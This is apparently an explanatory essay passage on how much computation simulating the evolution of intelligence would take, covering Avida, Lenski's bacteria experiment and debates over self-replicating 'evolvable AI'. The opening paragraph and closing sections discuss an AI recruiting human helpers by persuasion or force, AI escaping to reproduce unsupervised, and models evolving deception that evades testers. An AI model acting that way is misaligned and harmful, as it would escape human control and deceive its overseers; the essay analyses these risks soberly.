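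Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. He thinks that if people were willing to obey, an AI could direct all of society's work through people with cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them. Cotra thinks the danger grows well before the number of people needed reaches zero, because an AI that needed only a few thousand helpers, or a few hundred, might find enough of them by persuasion or force.

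## The computing cost of simulating the evolution of human intelligence

Simulated evolution could run through its generations much faster than even Binder's fastest robot economy could grow, since that economy would need months to double. The most ambitious use of that speed would be to repeat the evolution of human intelligence inside a computer. Researchers typically estimate that this would take a million billion times as much computing as developers now use to train a large AI model.

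### Counting the neurons

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers both argued that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers can probably produce it too. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) distinguish two versions of this argument. The first is that evolution's success shows the problem is not extremely hard, so people will solve it by some method. The second is that engineers could copy evolution itself, on computers fast enough to match the amount of selection that occurred in nature. One can estimate how much computation this would take.

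Shulman and Bostrom count only animals with nervous systems, which have existed for less than a billion years. They leave out most living things because much of evolution went into the chemistry of cells, which a machine that runs on electricity does not need. They count neurons rather than animals because scoring a candidate for intelligence requires letting its brain develop, learn and act, and this scoring usually takes more computation than any other part of simulated evolution.

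About 10<sup>19</sup> insects are alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, the total is:

10<sup>19</sup> × 10<sup>5</sup> = 10<sup>24</sup> neurons

Shulman and Bostrom multiply this by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10<sup>25</sup> neurons. People hardly affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than ten million of them, with less than a ten-millionth of the world's neurons.

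The simplest models of a neuron take about 1,000 FLOP for each second of its life. To fit a billion years into one year, the computer must also run a billion times faster than life did:

10<sup>25</sup> × 10<sup>3</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> = 10<sup>37</sup> FLOP per second

More detailed models require up to ten million times more computation, and models that treat groups of neurons as units require up to 1,000 times less. Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> FLOP per second, which Bostrom repeated in *Superintelligence*. The upper end follows from their figures, but the lower end should be 10<sup>34</sup>, and they do not explain the difference.

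The fastest computer when the estimate was made, Japan's K computer, managed 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. A century at that pace would increase computing power by a factor of about 10<sup>15</sup>, only just enough to reach the bottom of the published range.

These figures are speeds. A year has about 3 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so a computer running at 10<sup>37</sup> FLOP per second would perform about 3 × 10<sup>44</sup> FLOP in a year.

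Cotra made a similar estimate in 2020, in a report on when AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She compared the computing needed to train such an AI with six biological quantities, which she called anchors. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out her figures for evolution. A billion years is roughly 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, about 10<sup>21</sup> animals were alive at any time, and the average ancestor had the nervous system of a nematode worm, which performs about 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP per second:

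10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>21</sup> × 10<sup>4</sup> = 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP

Cotra's estimate is about 3,000 times lower than Shulman and Bostrom's 3 × 10<sup>44</sup>. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so Cotra's animals have about 33 times fewer neurons in total than Shulman and Bostrom's, and each neuron takes about 30 times less computation to simulate. Cotra also rounds a billion years down to 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, which accounts for the remaining factor of three.

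Cotra treated 10<sup>41</sup> as a soft upper limit because she assumed that human designers are at least as efficient as natural selection. She gave it a weight of only 10% in her forecast.

Ahuja and Schmidt tried to tighten the limit by starting from sunlight instead of animals. They calculated that the energy the Earth absorbed over a billion years could have powered at most about 2 × 10<sup>40</sup> FLOP at the efficiency of a human body, or 6 × 10<sup>40</sup> FLOP at the efficiency of the brain alone.

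These results are hard to reproduce. The Earth absorbs about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> joules a year. Even if a 20-watt brain performs only 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per second, one of the lowest estimates, a billion years of sunlight would power:

4 × 10<sup>24</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> × 10<sup>13</sup> / 20 = 2 × 10<sup>45</sup> FLOP

The published figures must therefore include another large reduction, perhaps for sunlight that never fed an animal, but the text does not explain it. The review was a two-month, part-time project, and its agreement with Cotra's estimate only weakly supports that estimate.

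### Comparison with today's computers

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer said that most of the company's Claude models released that year took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). On the forum LessWrong, backslashN points out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that this figure includes the later stages of training. A commenter replied that the largest models may have used more.

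Cotra's estimate of 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP for simulating evolution is 15 powers of ten higher than a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. By her figures, the world's animals performed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP every second, so that training run is equivalent to ten seconds of evolution. Ahuja and Schmidt make the same comparison for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, whose training took about 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, equivalent to about two seconds of evolution.

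A cluster of 100,000 B200s could perform at most 2.25 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second. To reach Cotra's total, it would need:

10<sup>41</sup> / (2.25 × 10<sup>20</sup>) ≈ 4.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> seconds ≈ 14 trillion years

On present hardware, simulating the evolution of human intelligence would take a thousand times the age of the universe, which is 14,000 times as long as natural evolution took.

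Hendrycks's suggestion that an AI could achieve in hours what takes evolution hundreds of thousands of years looks no more plausible if the computer has to simulate brains. If the simulation included only people, with 10<sup>18</sup> neurons in all, and used the simplest neuron model, four or five such clusters could run it in real time. Simulating 100,000 years in ten hours would take about 400 million clusters.

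Evolving the self-editing programs Hendrycks has in mind would take less computing power, because a computer might test each one in milliseconds instead of simulating its whole life. But nobody knows of a quick test that reliably selects for general intelligence.

Computers keep improving, of course. If the computing power used in one training run grew fourfold a year, a gap of 15 powers of ten would close in:

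log(10<sup>15</sup>) / log 4 = 15 / 0.602 ≈ 25 years

Growth may be somewhat slower than that. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate the gap would take 29 years to close.

At the B200's 4.4 × 10<sup>−13</sup> joules per FLOP, the simulation would use 4.4 × 10<sup>28</sup> joules, as much energy as the Earth absorbs from the Sun in 11,000 years. More efficient chips would reduce this, but without reversible computing, Landauer's limit would still require about 2.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> joules if each FLOP erased 1,000 bits, more than 500 times the energy that humanity used in 2010.

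The supply of chips is a more immediate obstacle. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Companies with a quarter of the total could quadruple their computing power by taking the rest, but only once. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that their growth would then depend more directly on how fast the whole industry makes chips.

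Better software could shorten the wait. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the efficiency of AI algorithms improves about sixfold a year. If simulations of evolution improved at the same rate, fourfold annual growth in computing would bring the combined gain to 24-fold a year and close the gap in 11 years. However, the estimate is based on AI models, and there is no evidence that the computing needed to evolve a brain from scratch falls sixfold every year.

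### Winfield's energy estimate

The roboticist Winfield, in *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, calculated the energy cost in a different way, starting from the simulated robots that researchers already evolve. If simulating and testing one candidate takes energy e, then evolving it over g generations with p individuals in each takes:

E = g × p × e

A simulated robot with about as many neurons as a nematode uses roughly 9 joules an hour. A real organism of about that size uses 0.004 joules, some 2,000 times less. Simulating a candidate with a human-sized brain would take far more energy, because a human brain has vastly more connections than a worm's and a more intelligent candidate takes longer to test. Winfield guesses that one such candidate would take 0.1 exajoules (10<sup>17</sup> joules).

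He then multiplies by a million to account for the generations, the individuals, the other species that would also have to evolve, and the runs that fail. The total is 100,000 exajoules, nearly 200 times the roughly 539 exajoules that humanity used in 2010.

Both factors are very uncertain. The calculation gives every candidate a human-sized brain, although most of evolution worked on much smaller ones, so 0.1 exajoules per candidate is probably too high as an average. But a million candidates is very few. It allows for only a thousand generations of a thousand individuals, with no other species and no failed runs, and Winfield describes the figure as very optimistic. His total of 100,000 exajoules would power only about 2 × 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP on B200s, about 400,000 times less than Cotra's total.

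Winfield also estimates how much energy natural evolution used. His lower bound is 8,000 exajoules, the food energy of seven ancestral species over 3.5 billion years. His upper bound is 5.7 × 10<sup>12</sup> exajoules, all the sunlight available to life. He suspects that simulating a complex system always takes more energy than the system uses. That is plausible for a faithful copy, but engineers may not need one to produce intelligence.

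### Bodies and surroundings

Counting only neurons may make the estimate too low, because a programmer would also have to simulate the animals' bodies, food, predators and weather.

Ahuja and Schmidt collected several estimates of this additional computation. Nuño Sempere looked at existing simulations. A computer that runs the video game *Minecraft* performs up to about 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per second, so running it for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds would add 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. A supercomputer that simulates the global atmosphere would add 4 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP. Both are negligible compared with 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP.

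But one game of *Minecraft* could not hold 10<sup>21</sup> animals. If every animal needed a computer like that for its own surroundings, the total would be 5 × 10<sup>48</sup> FLOP, or 50 million times Cotra's estimate. If neighbouring animals shared their surroundings, the cost could be much lower. Doubling Cotra's budget would provide another 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP per second, and the Earth's surface is about 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> square metres:

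10<sup>25</sup> / (5 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP per second per square metre

That is enough for four *Minecraft* computers on every ten-by-ten-metre square. Such a world would have fairly detailed landscapes but no realistic chemistry.

Ege Erdil avoided deciding how detailed the simulation must be by treating the whole Earth as a computer powered by sunlight. He started from Landauer's limit, made large deductions for waste, and arrived at 10<sup>45</sup> FLOP. The blogger meanderingmoose assumed one FLOP per second for every atom in ten billion people, then multiplied by a million for the rest of nature to get 10<sup>60</sup> FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt consider that multiplier arbitrary and think one FLOP per second per atom is far too little for a real molecular simulation.

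The last column of the table shows how long fourfold growth would take to reach each total, starting from 10<sup>26</sup>.

| Estimate | Total FLOP | Years at fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt, upper bound | 2 × 10<sup>40</sup> | 24 |
| Cotra | 10<sup>41</sup> | 25 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, simplest neuron model | 3 × 10<sup>44</sup> | 31 |
| Erdil, energy from sunlight | 10<sup>45</sup> | 32 |
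| Shulman and Bostrom, most detailed neuron model | 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> | 42 |
| meanderingmoose, every atom | 10<sup>60</sup> | 56 |

If growth in computing never slowed, people could simulate every atom only about three decades after they could simulate every neuron. That isn't credible, which is another reason not to treat the 25-year figure as a predicted date.

Shulman and Bostrom doubt that a realistic world is necessary. AI programs already learn in very abstract environments, such as games and mathematical proofs, and a world designed to reward reasoning might produce intelligence sooner than a savannah would. They also consider letting simulated brains control real robots, which would avoid the need to simulate physics. But robots move in real time, so important steps of evolution might take millions of years to repeat.

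### What engineers could skip

The estimate may also be much too high, because evolution was not directed at producing intelligence. Large brains use energy and take a long time to mature, and where most animals die young, the ability to learn has little time to be useful. Much of natural selection also acted on other traits, such as those involved in the contest between parasites and immune systems, and mutations that have always been lethal keep occurring.

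An engineer could avoid much of this waste by selecting only for intelligence, using gradually harder tests, and by starting again when a population got stuck. Shulman and Bostrom think this could save 5, 10 or even 25 powers of ten, and they see no good way to choose between these figures. If the full simulation takes 3 × 10<sup>44</sup> FLOP, saving five powers of ten leaves 3 × 10<sup>39</sup>, which is still out of reach, while saving 25 leaves 3 × 10<sup>19</sup>, which a single B200 could perform in under four hours. If savings that large were easy to find, somebody would probably have found them by now.

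The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy reviewed work on evolutionary methods in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018) and found no case in which evolution had produced nontrivial software from scratch without human help. He concluded that evolving such software takes too much computation for the methods people had tried.

Mind Matters' *Can Computers Evolve to Program Themselves Without Programmers?* quotes Yampolskiy's argument at length. He thought that most improvements in the field came from using more computing power to search more of the possible solutions, and that evolutionary methods fail where fitness does not change smoothly. Many small changes to an animal's genes leave it slightly better or worse off, while a small change to a program often stops it from working.

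A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose that a program has 100 instructions and each could be any of 50 kinds. If a candidate scores nothing until every instruction is right, the search has to go through up to:

50<sup>100</sup> ≈ 10<sup>170</sup> programs

If the score rises with each correct instruction, the search can find them one at a time, and 50 × 100 = 5,000 attempts are enough. In a footnote, Shulman and Bostrom cite Eric Baum's very rough estimate that between 10<sup>30</sup> and 10<sup>40</sup> creatures have ever lived. Evolution therefore cannot have found human intelligence by trying every possibility. It must have followed a path of gradual improvements, and engineers would need to find one too.

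Yampolskiy also compares the living world with a computer, citing an estimate that all the DNA on Earth, if read at once, would perform 10<sup>39</sup> operations per second. That is about 10<sup>22</sup> times as many as one of the leading supercomputers of the time. The estimate is less useful than the neuron counts because most DNA has nothing to do with intelligence. His review is stronger as a record of what evolutionary methods had achieved by 2018. It concerns software that evolves from nothing, and it is easier to start the search from a working program.

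Today's AI models mostly learn by backpropagation, which calculates in which direction to change every parameter of a network. Simulated evolution changes the network at random and measures only whether the whole network did better or worse. Partly for this reason, some critics of Cotra's report wanted to give the evolution anchor even less weight. Marius Hobbhahn proposed 3%.

### The selection effect

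All these estimates assume that evolution would produce intelligence again if it were rerun. The fact that it did so once is weak evidence for this because of an observation selection effect, which is that observers only find themselves on planets where evolution produced observers. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life, the inhabitants of such a planet would find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence nearly always evolved.

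Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, contrasts intelligence with sonar, which bats use to find their way. People could have evolved on a planet without bats, so the existence of sonar is real evidence that it is not too hard to evolve. Suppose that sonar exists on either 1% or 100% of the planets with observers, and that both seem equally likely at first. Finding sonar on Earth changes the odds by:

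P(sonar, if common) / P(sonar, if rare) = 1 / 0.01 = 100

For intelligence, both probabilities are 1 because every planet with observers has it. The ratio is also 1, so the observation changes nothing.

If intelligence evolves on only one planet in a million, an engineer would have to simulate about a million planets, which would raise Cotra's estimate from 10<sup>41</sup> to 10<sup>47</sup> FLOP. If it evolves on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup>, no computer would be powerful enough. Erdil thinks the correction is probably no larger than a factor of a million.

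Whether the ratio is 1 depends on an unsettled question in philosophy, on which Shulman and Bostrom consider two principles. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers that exist, which gives the ratio of 1. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, a person's own existence is also evidence for theories with many observers. If a coin toss decides whether ten people or a thousand come into being, anyone who exists should consider the thousand 100 times as likely. By the same reasoning, intelligence is almost certainly easy to evolve, because there would be far more observers if it were.

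The Self-Indication Assumption would save the argument, but it has unwelcome consequences. Someone who accepts the assumption should stay confident that intelligence evolves easily even if the biological evidence were a trillion trillion to one against it. If they give any chance to a universe with infinitely many people like themselves, they must also be certain that they live in one. Shulman and Bostrom therefore also look for evidence that doesn't depend on this assumption.

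Some evidence about how hard it is to evolve intelligence comes from abilities that evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny worm with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also evolved memory and tool use. Crows and elephants became intelligent separately from our ancestors too. The selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved in the observers' own lineage, so these other cases suggest that getting from a worm's brain to a crow's is not extraordinarily hard.

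This evidence doesn't establish that the earliest or latest steps toward human intelligence were likely. All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestral worm, so the origin of neurons, or some hidden feature of that worm, could have been extreme luck. Octopuses and crows also didn't reach human intelligence. That step could be very rare, although humans may also have prevented other species from taking it by filling that niche first.

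More evidence comes from timing, in an argument by the physicist Brandon Carter that the economist Robin Hanson developed. Suppose that intelligence requires n hard steps in a row, each of which would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing all of them by time t is then roughly proportional to t<sup>n</sup>. Life on Earth has had about 4.4 billion years, and the Sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable in another 1.1 billion. Of all the planets that complete the steps within 5.5 billion years, the share that do so as early as the Earth is:

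(4.4 / 5.5)<sup>n</sup> = 0.8<sup>n</sup>

With seven hard steps, this probability is 21%, and with 100 it is about one in five billion. Evolution therefore probably did not depend on hundreds of hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split.

The timing of evolutionary steps limits how many hard steps there could have been, but it doesn't show how hard each one was. Hanson compares the steps to locks that a burglar must pick by trial and error within an hour. If people hear only about the burglars who succeed, a lock that normally takes ten hours and one that normally takes a million years will both seem to have taken a fraction of an hour. So a few extremely improbable steps would leave the same record as a few moderately improbable ones.

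The timing of the luck matters to an engineer because a simulation could start after any hard steps that came early. Shulman points out that someone designing an AI does not have to reinvent multicellular life and can study the nervous systems of living animals. Erdil similarly argues that no correction is necessary if everything that matters for general intelligence evolved within the last ten million years.

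### An upper limit on one method

If intelligence did not evolve on Earth through unusual luck, and a simple simulated environment is enough to evolve it, then 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP is a rough upper limit on the computation needed to produce human-level intelligence by simulated evolution. If either condition fails, the amount needed could be higher. Either way, 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP is not a minimum for AI in general, because engineers can use methods that evolution did not have. Shulman's examples of things that are easier for people than for evolution include supersonic flight and nuclear fission.

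Some critics doubt that FLOP are the right thing to count. Ahuja and Schmidt repeat an analogy in which a Victorian scientist tries to predict the first spaceship by extrapolating the size of ships until they are as big as the Moon, when spaceflight depended on the invention of rockets. Carl Shulman has answered this kind of criticism by arguing that advances in AI software have mostly followed increases in computing power, because researchers soon find the best methods for the computers they have. Both views could be right, since computing power can be essential to AI even if the amount that evolution used is irrelevant.

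AI has advanced without replaying evolution. Developers train a large network to predict text and other data, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) ("Anthropic responds to OpenAI's 'AI speed limit' proposal") shows how much reinforcement learning can add. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 predicted text about equally well after their first stage of training, but o1, which had much more reinforcement learning, scored 142.5 on an index of general capability, compared with 127 for GPT-4o.

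Reinforcement learning resembles selection in that the system keeps what succeeds. But it usually adjusts the weights of one network instead of breeding a population, and it starts from a network already trained on an enormous amount of human writing. People with evolved brains wrote that text, so the developers could use some of what evolution had produced without the computation needed to produce it again.

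## Digital organisms, bacteria and AI that might evolve by itself

Researchers have been evolving simple programs for decades, though no computer can simulate the evolution of something as complex as a human brain. The biologist Richard Lenski has led a long experiment with bacteria and helped run another with programs that copy themselves. In both experiments, a population evolved a complex new ability, which lets us compare generations of programs with generations of bacteria.

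### How small programs evolved a logic function

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used Avida, software in which short programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. Each program, or digital organism, is a loop of instructions drawn from 26 kinds. The ancestor had 50 instructions, of which 15 copied the program and 35 did nothing, so mutations could change those 35 without breaking the copying. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* describes a similar feature in von Neumann's theoretical design for a self-reproducing machine, where damage to the copying parts leaves the machine unable to reproduce, but its descendants inherit any change to an attached extra part.

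Avida's world held 3,600 organisms. Each new copy took its parent's place or one of the eight places around it, and killed whatever was there. Each instruction had a 0.25% chance of changing during copying, and each copy had a 5% chance of gaining an instruction and a 5% chance of losing one. The expected number of mutations when the ancestor copied itself was therefore:

50 × 0.0025 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.225

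Organisms needed energy to run their instructions, and they could earn more by performing logic functions on 32-digit binary numbers. The researchers rewarded nine functions. The hardest was EQU ("equals"), which gives 1 wherever two numbers have the same digit and 0 wherever they differ. Only one of the 26 instructions does any logic. It is called nand, and it gives 0 if both inputs are 1, and otherwise 1. Building EQU from it takes at least five steps, for example:

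m = A nand B; p = A nand m; q = B nand m; x = p nand q; EQU = x nand x

| A | B | m | p | q | x | EQU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The reward doubled with every nand that a function needed, so the simplest functions doubled an organism's energy, and EQU, which needed five, multiplied it by 32.

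Each run lasted 15,873 generations, measured by the time the ancestor took to reproduce. EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 runs. In another 50 runs that rewarded only EQU, it never evolved, even though these populations tested more programs, 21.5 million on average compared with 12.2 million. Both totals are tiny fractions of the roughly 5.6 × 10<sup>70</sup> possible programs of the ancestor's length.

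No particular intermediate step was essential. When the researchers stopped rewarding one or two of the simpler functions, EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 runs. Lenski and colleagues anticipate the objection that they rigged the experiment by rewarding useful intermediate steps, and answer that evolutionary theory requires such steps.

The route to EQU was also indirect. In one run the researchers traced in full, it appeared at the 111th change in the winner's line of descent. The first organism to perform it had 60 instructions and needed 35 of them for the task. The mutation just before this one had destroyed a simpler function and cut the organism's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that earlier mutation, EQU disappeared. A search that rejected every mutation that lowered fitness would have missed this route.

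### Bacteria since 1988

Lenski began the Long-Term Evolution Experiment in February 1988 with 12 flasks of the bacterium *E. coli*. Every day, someone moves 1% of each population into a fresh flask of glucose solution, where it grows back a hundredfold. The number of doublings a day is:

log<sub>2</sub> 100 ≈ 6.6

*Antibiotic susceptibility of Escherichia coli is affected by evolutionary history* reports a separate experiment in which bacteria from the same flasks went through 1,000 generations in 151 days, the same pace.

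The Long-Term Evolution Experiment had reached 82,000 generations when it restarted at Michigan State University on 10 September 2025, after three years in Texas, according to the experiment's *Return of the coli*. If it has run every day since, it reached about 85,000 in early December 2026.

The flasks also contain citrate, which helps the cells obtain iron. *E. coli* can eat citrate only in special circumstances. In 2003, after about 31,000 generations, bacteria in one flask began eating it, according to Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025). The flask became visibly cloudier because citrate was far more plentiful than glucose. At first the bacteria used citrate inefficiently because their metabolism had evolved to run on sugar.

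The experiment has a biological version of a checkpoint. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze samples that they can later revive. Michigan State University's *Evolution in Action* describes how this let them stop for six months during the COVID-19 pandemic and then continue from the same point. If something contaminates a flask, they go back to an earlier sample. The Barrick lab's *80,000 Generations* notes that such accidents had left the citrate-eating population 2,500 generations behind most of the others, which is more than a year's growth. So living things can have backups too, although people have to freeze and revive them, which is much easier with bacteria than with animals.

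### What a generation is worth

Lenski and colleagues do not report how long their Avida runs took, but one can estimate it. On average, each of 3,600 organisms carried out 30 instructions in each of 100,000 rounds:

3,600 × 30 × 100,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10<sup>10</sup> instructions

At a million of these instructions a second, a run would take three hours, and a day would allow about 127,000 generations. That is 19,000 times as many as the bacteria go through in that time.

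| | Avida | *E. coli* |
|---|---|---|
| Populations | 50 | 12 |
| Generations | 15,873 per run | About 85,000 by December 2026 |
| Generations per day | 127,000, at the assumed speed | 6.6 |
| New ability | EQU, in 23 runs | Eating citrate, in one flask |
| First appearance | About 4,400 generations, in the traced run | About 31,000 generations |

Populations can evolve by different amounts over the same number of generations, partly because some produce more variants than others. At the ancestor's mutation rate, Avida's 3,600 organisms produced about 800 mutations per generation. A flask holds hundreds of millions of bacteria by the end of the day. Even if only one in every thousand or two thousand divisions produces a mutation, the bacteria produce tens of thousands of mutations per generation, in a genome with millions of DNA letters, compared with 50 instructions in Avida.

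EQU was useful only because the researchers had put it on a list of nine rewarded functions. The bacteria, by contrast, gained a source of energy that the experimenters had not planned to offer, since the citrate in the flasks was not meant as food. No organism in that version of Avida could have done the same. More generations would have given it more chances to evolve all nine functions, but could not have added new rewards.

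Fast simulations are still useful to biologists. In August 2025, Lenski's laboratory released STEPS, a program that simulates the *E. coli* experiment. Users can change the mutation rate or the share of bacteria transferred each day and quickly see how this affects the pace of evolution.

### When a simulated world runs out of problems

Researchers call evolution open-ended if it keeps producing new, adaptive forms with no built-in limit on their diversity or complexity. *Characterizing open-ended evolution through undecidability mechanisms in random Boolean networks* cites life on Earth as the practical example. The underlying physics and chemistry have barely changed in about four billion years, yet new combinations of forms and functions keep appearing with no clear sign of saturation.

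Avida's rewards, by contrast, had a ceiling. They multiplied together, and an organism could earn each one only once in its life. The most that all nine functions could add to its energy was:

2 × 2 × 4 × 4 × 8 × 8 × 16 × 16 × 32 = 2<sup>25</sup> ≈ 34 million times

In the traced run, the winner's ancestors could perform all nine functions from the 306th change onwards. The lineage changed 38 more times before the run ended, but none of those changes could earn a new reward. After that point, selection could only preserve the organisms' existing abilities or make them copy themselves more efficiently.

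Improvement does not always stop so abruptly in a simple world. The bacteria have lived in the same glucose solution since 1988, and their fitness was still rising after 50,000 generations. It followed a power law, under which each tenfold increase in generations multiplies fitness by about the same factor, so progress slows but has no fixed ceiling. However, most of this progress is faster growth on the same food, which falls far short of the new ways of life that open-endedness requires.

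Digital organisms can create new problems for one another. In Tierra, a digital world that the biologist Tom Ray designed more than 30 years ago, programs competed for memory and processor time, and nobody wrote a fitness function. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes how parasites evolved that left out the resource-intensive copying instructions and used their neighbours' instead. Their hosts became resistant, and then other programs evolved that exploited the parasites. In later experiments in Avida, hosts and parasites evolved together and repeatedly produced more complex functions. Such an arms race can continue after a fixed list of rewards would have run out, but the organisms are still competing for the few resources that the programmer supplied.

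Recent simulations sustain variety for longer but have not matched the biosphere. In *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), digital organisms live on a grid, and their cells copy themselves with no goal set from outside. In one run of 1,000 generations, cells kept dying and leaving room for new ones, so different lineages survived. In another run, without the limit imposed in the first, the organisms filled the grid. Few cells then died, few new organisms formed, and the world settled into stable colonies. In *Evolutionary Systems Thinking* (2026), selection arose without a programmer imposing it, but the paper states that this does not establish open-ended evolution in the strongest sense.

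A world connected to the internet would have many more problems and resources than any of these grids, and language models can already write new programs to deal with them. This combination has prompted the recent concern that AI might begin to evolve by itself.

### Adding whole functions at once

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning in the journal *PNAS* about what they call evolvable AI, meaning AI systems that copy themselves with heritable variation and so undergo natural selection. According to their abstract, which The Living Library reprints, such systems may soon emerge from current trends in AI.

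Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) predicts that AI will evolve faster than life because it need not wait for random mutations. A language model could work out which ability it lacks, find existing code that provides it and add the code in one piece. The article compares this to the way bacteria become resistant to antibiotics by taking up genes that other lineages have already evolved. An AI could also pass on what it had learned.

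Avida suggests how much time this could save. The 23 successful populations took between 51 and 721 genetic changes to reach EQU. The researchers wrote a program that performs it in 19 instructions, and an organism able to find that program and insert it correctly could have gained EQU in a single step. But an AI could gain an ability this way only if someone had already written the code. Otherwise, it would have to invent the ability and would need a way to test whether it worked.

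Lo and Zhao (2026) compare the speeds mathematically in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*. In their model, each individual chooses one of two actions, and only one of them leads to offspring in each generation. If the first action succeeds with probability p, a lineage grows fastest when a share p of its members choose it. A lineage whose members all chose the same action would die out the first time that action failed.

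Suppose that p changes from 0.5 to 0.6. Individuals who already choose the first action 60% of the time then grow faster than those who still choose it 50% of the time. Their advantage in growth per generation is:

Δ = 0.6 ln (0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln (0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.02

If one individual in a million has the better behaviour at the start, natural selection alone takes roughly this long to make it common:

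ln (1,000,000) / 0.02 ≈ 690 generations

Learning can be much faster if offspring inherit what their parents learned. If each generation closes a tenth of the remaining gap between its behaviour and the best behaviour, 90% of the gap is gone after 22 generations. This works even if no individual had the best behaviour at the start.

An AI might also try several variants of itself in each generation and keep the best before it learns. If the best variant can close only a tenth of the gap, search and learning together leave at least 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of the gap each generation starts with. Closing 90% of the original gap then takes at least 11 generations, however many variants the AI tries. Extra variants help more on easier problems.

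These large gains depend on the generous assumption that every variant in the basic model moves in the right direction and that an outside evaluator can tell which one is closest to the goal. Lo and Zhao also examine what happens when the evaluator has the wrong goal. More search then brings the AI to the wrong behaviour sooner, while its measured performance keeps improving. Natural selection acting on real results could correct this, but perhaps only slowly.

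### Domesticated or feral

Müller and colleagues distinguish two ways AI could evolve. In a breeder scenario, people choose the criteria and decide which systems to copy, as farmers do with cattle. In an ecosystem scenario, systems copy themselves in an open environment, and those that are good at spreading become common whether or not anyone wants them. Müller and colleagues consider the ecosystem scenario much more dangerous because selfish copying reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception. Tierra's parasites show that such behavior can evolve among programs far too simple to intend harm.

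The philosopher Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich had already drawn a similar distinction in *The Selfish Machine*. Both agree that AI systems that "go feral" and reproduce without supervision could gravely endanger human societies, but they disagree with Müller and colleagues about how close that is. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry argues that today's AI is thoroughly domesticated because people control its reproduction.

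His main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI system that rewrites its own code. It picks a program from an archive of earlier versions, uses a language model to modify it, and tests the result on programming problems. Müller and colleagues see this as a step towards open evolution. Boudry replies that people chose the tests, and that the tests largely determine which versions are used to produce new ones.

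Müller and colleagues doubt that domestication will remain safe, because developers breed AI for intelligence, which might help it escape, whereas farmers breed animals for traits such as milk or fur, which do not. Boudry answers that decades of selection have made chess programs far better than any grandmaster without making them harder to control. The comparison is weak, since a chess program can only move pieces, while many current AI systems can run code and use the internet. But it does show that skill alone does not make a program try to escape.

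Control is also spread among many people. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose developer has published its weights, and some users may select for the ability to deceive or attack. Boudry compares these users to the thousands of separate breeders who produced the different kinds of dog. A criminal who breeds a harmful AI is still choosing its traits, so Boudry would blame the criminal rather than blind evolution, a distinction that may help explain the harm but does little for the victims.

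Antibiotics that kill most bacteria leave the resistant ones to multiply. Müller and colleagues expect the same effect from imperfect attempts to control an AI that already reproduces by itself. Boudry points out that companies retrain models that deceive, which should make deception rarer. But this selection is also imperfect, because testers can select only against deception they notice. Models that deceive more skilfully would pass their tests along with honest ones.

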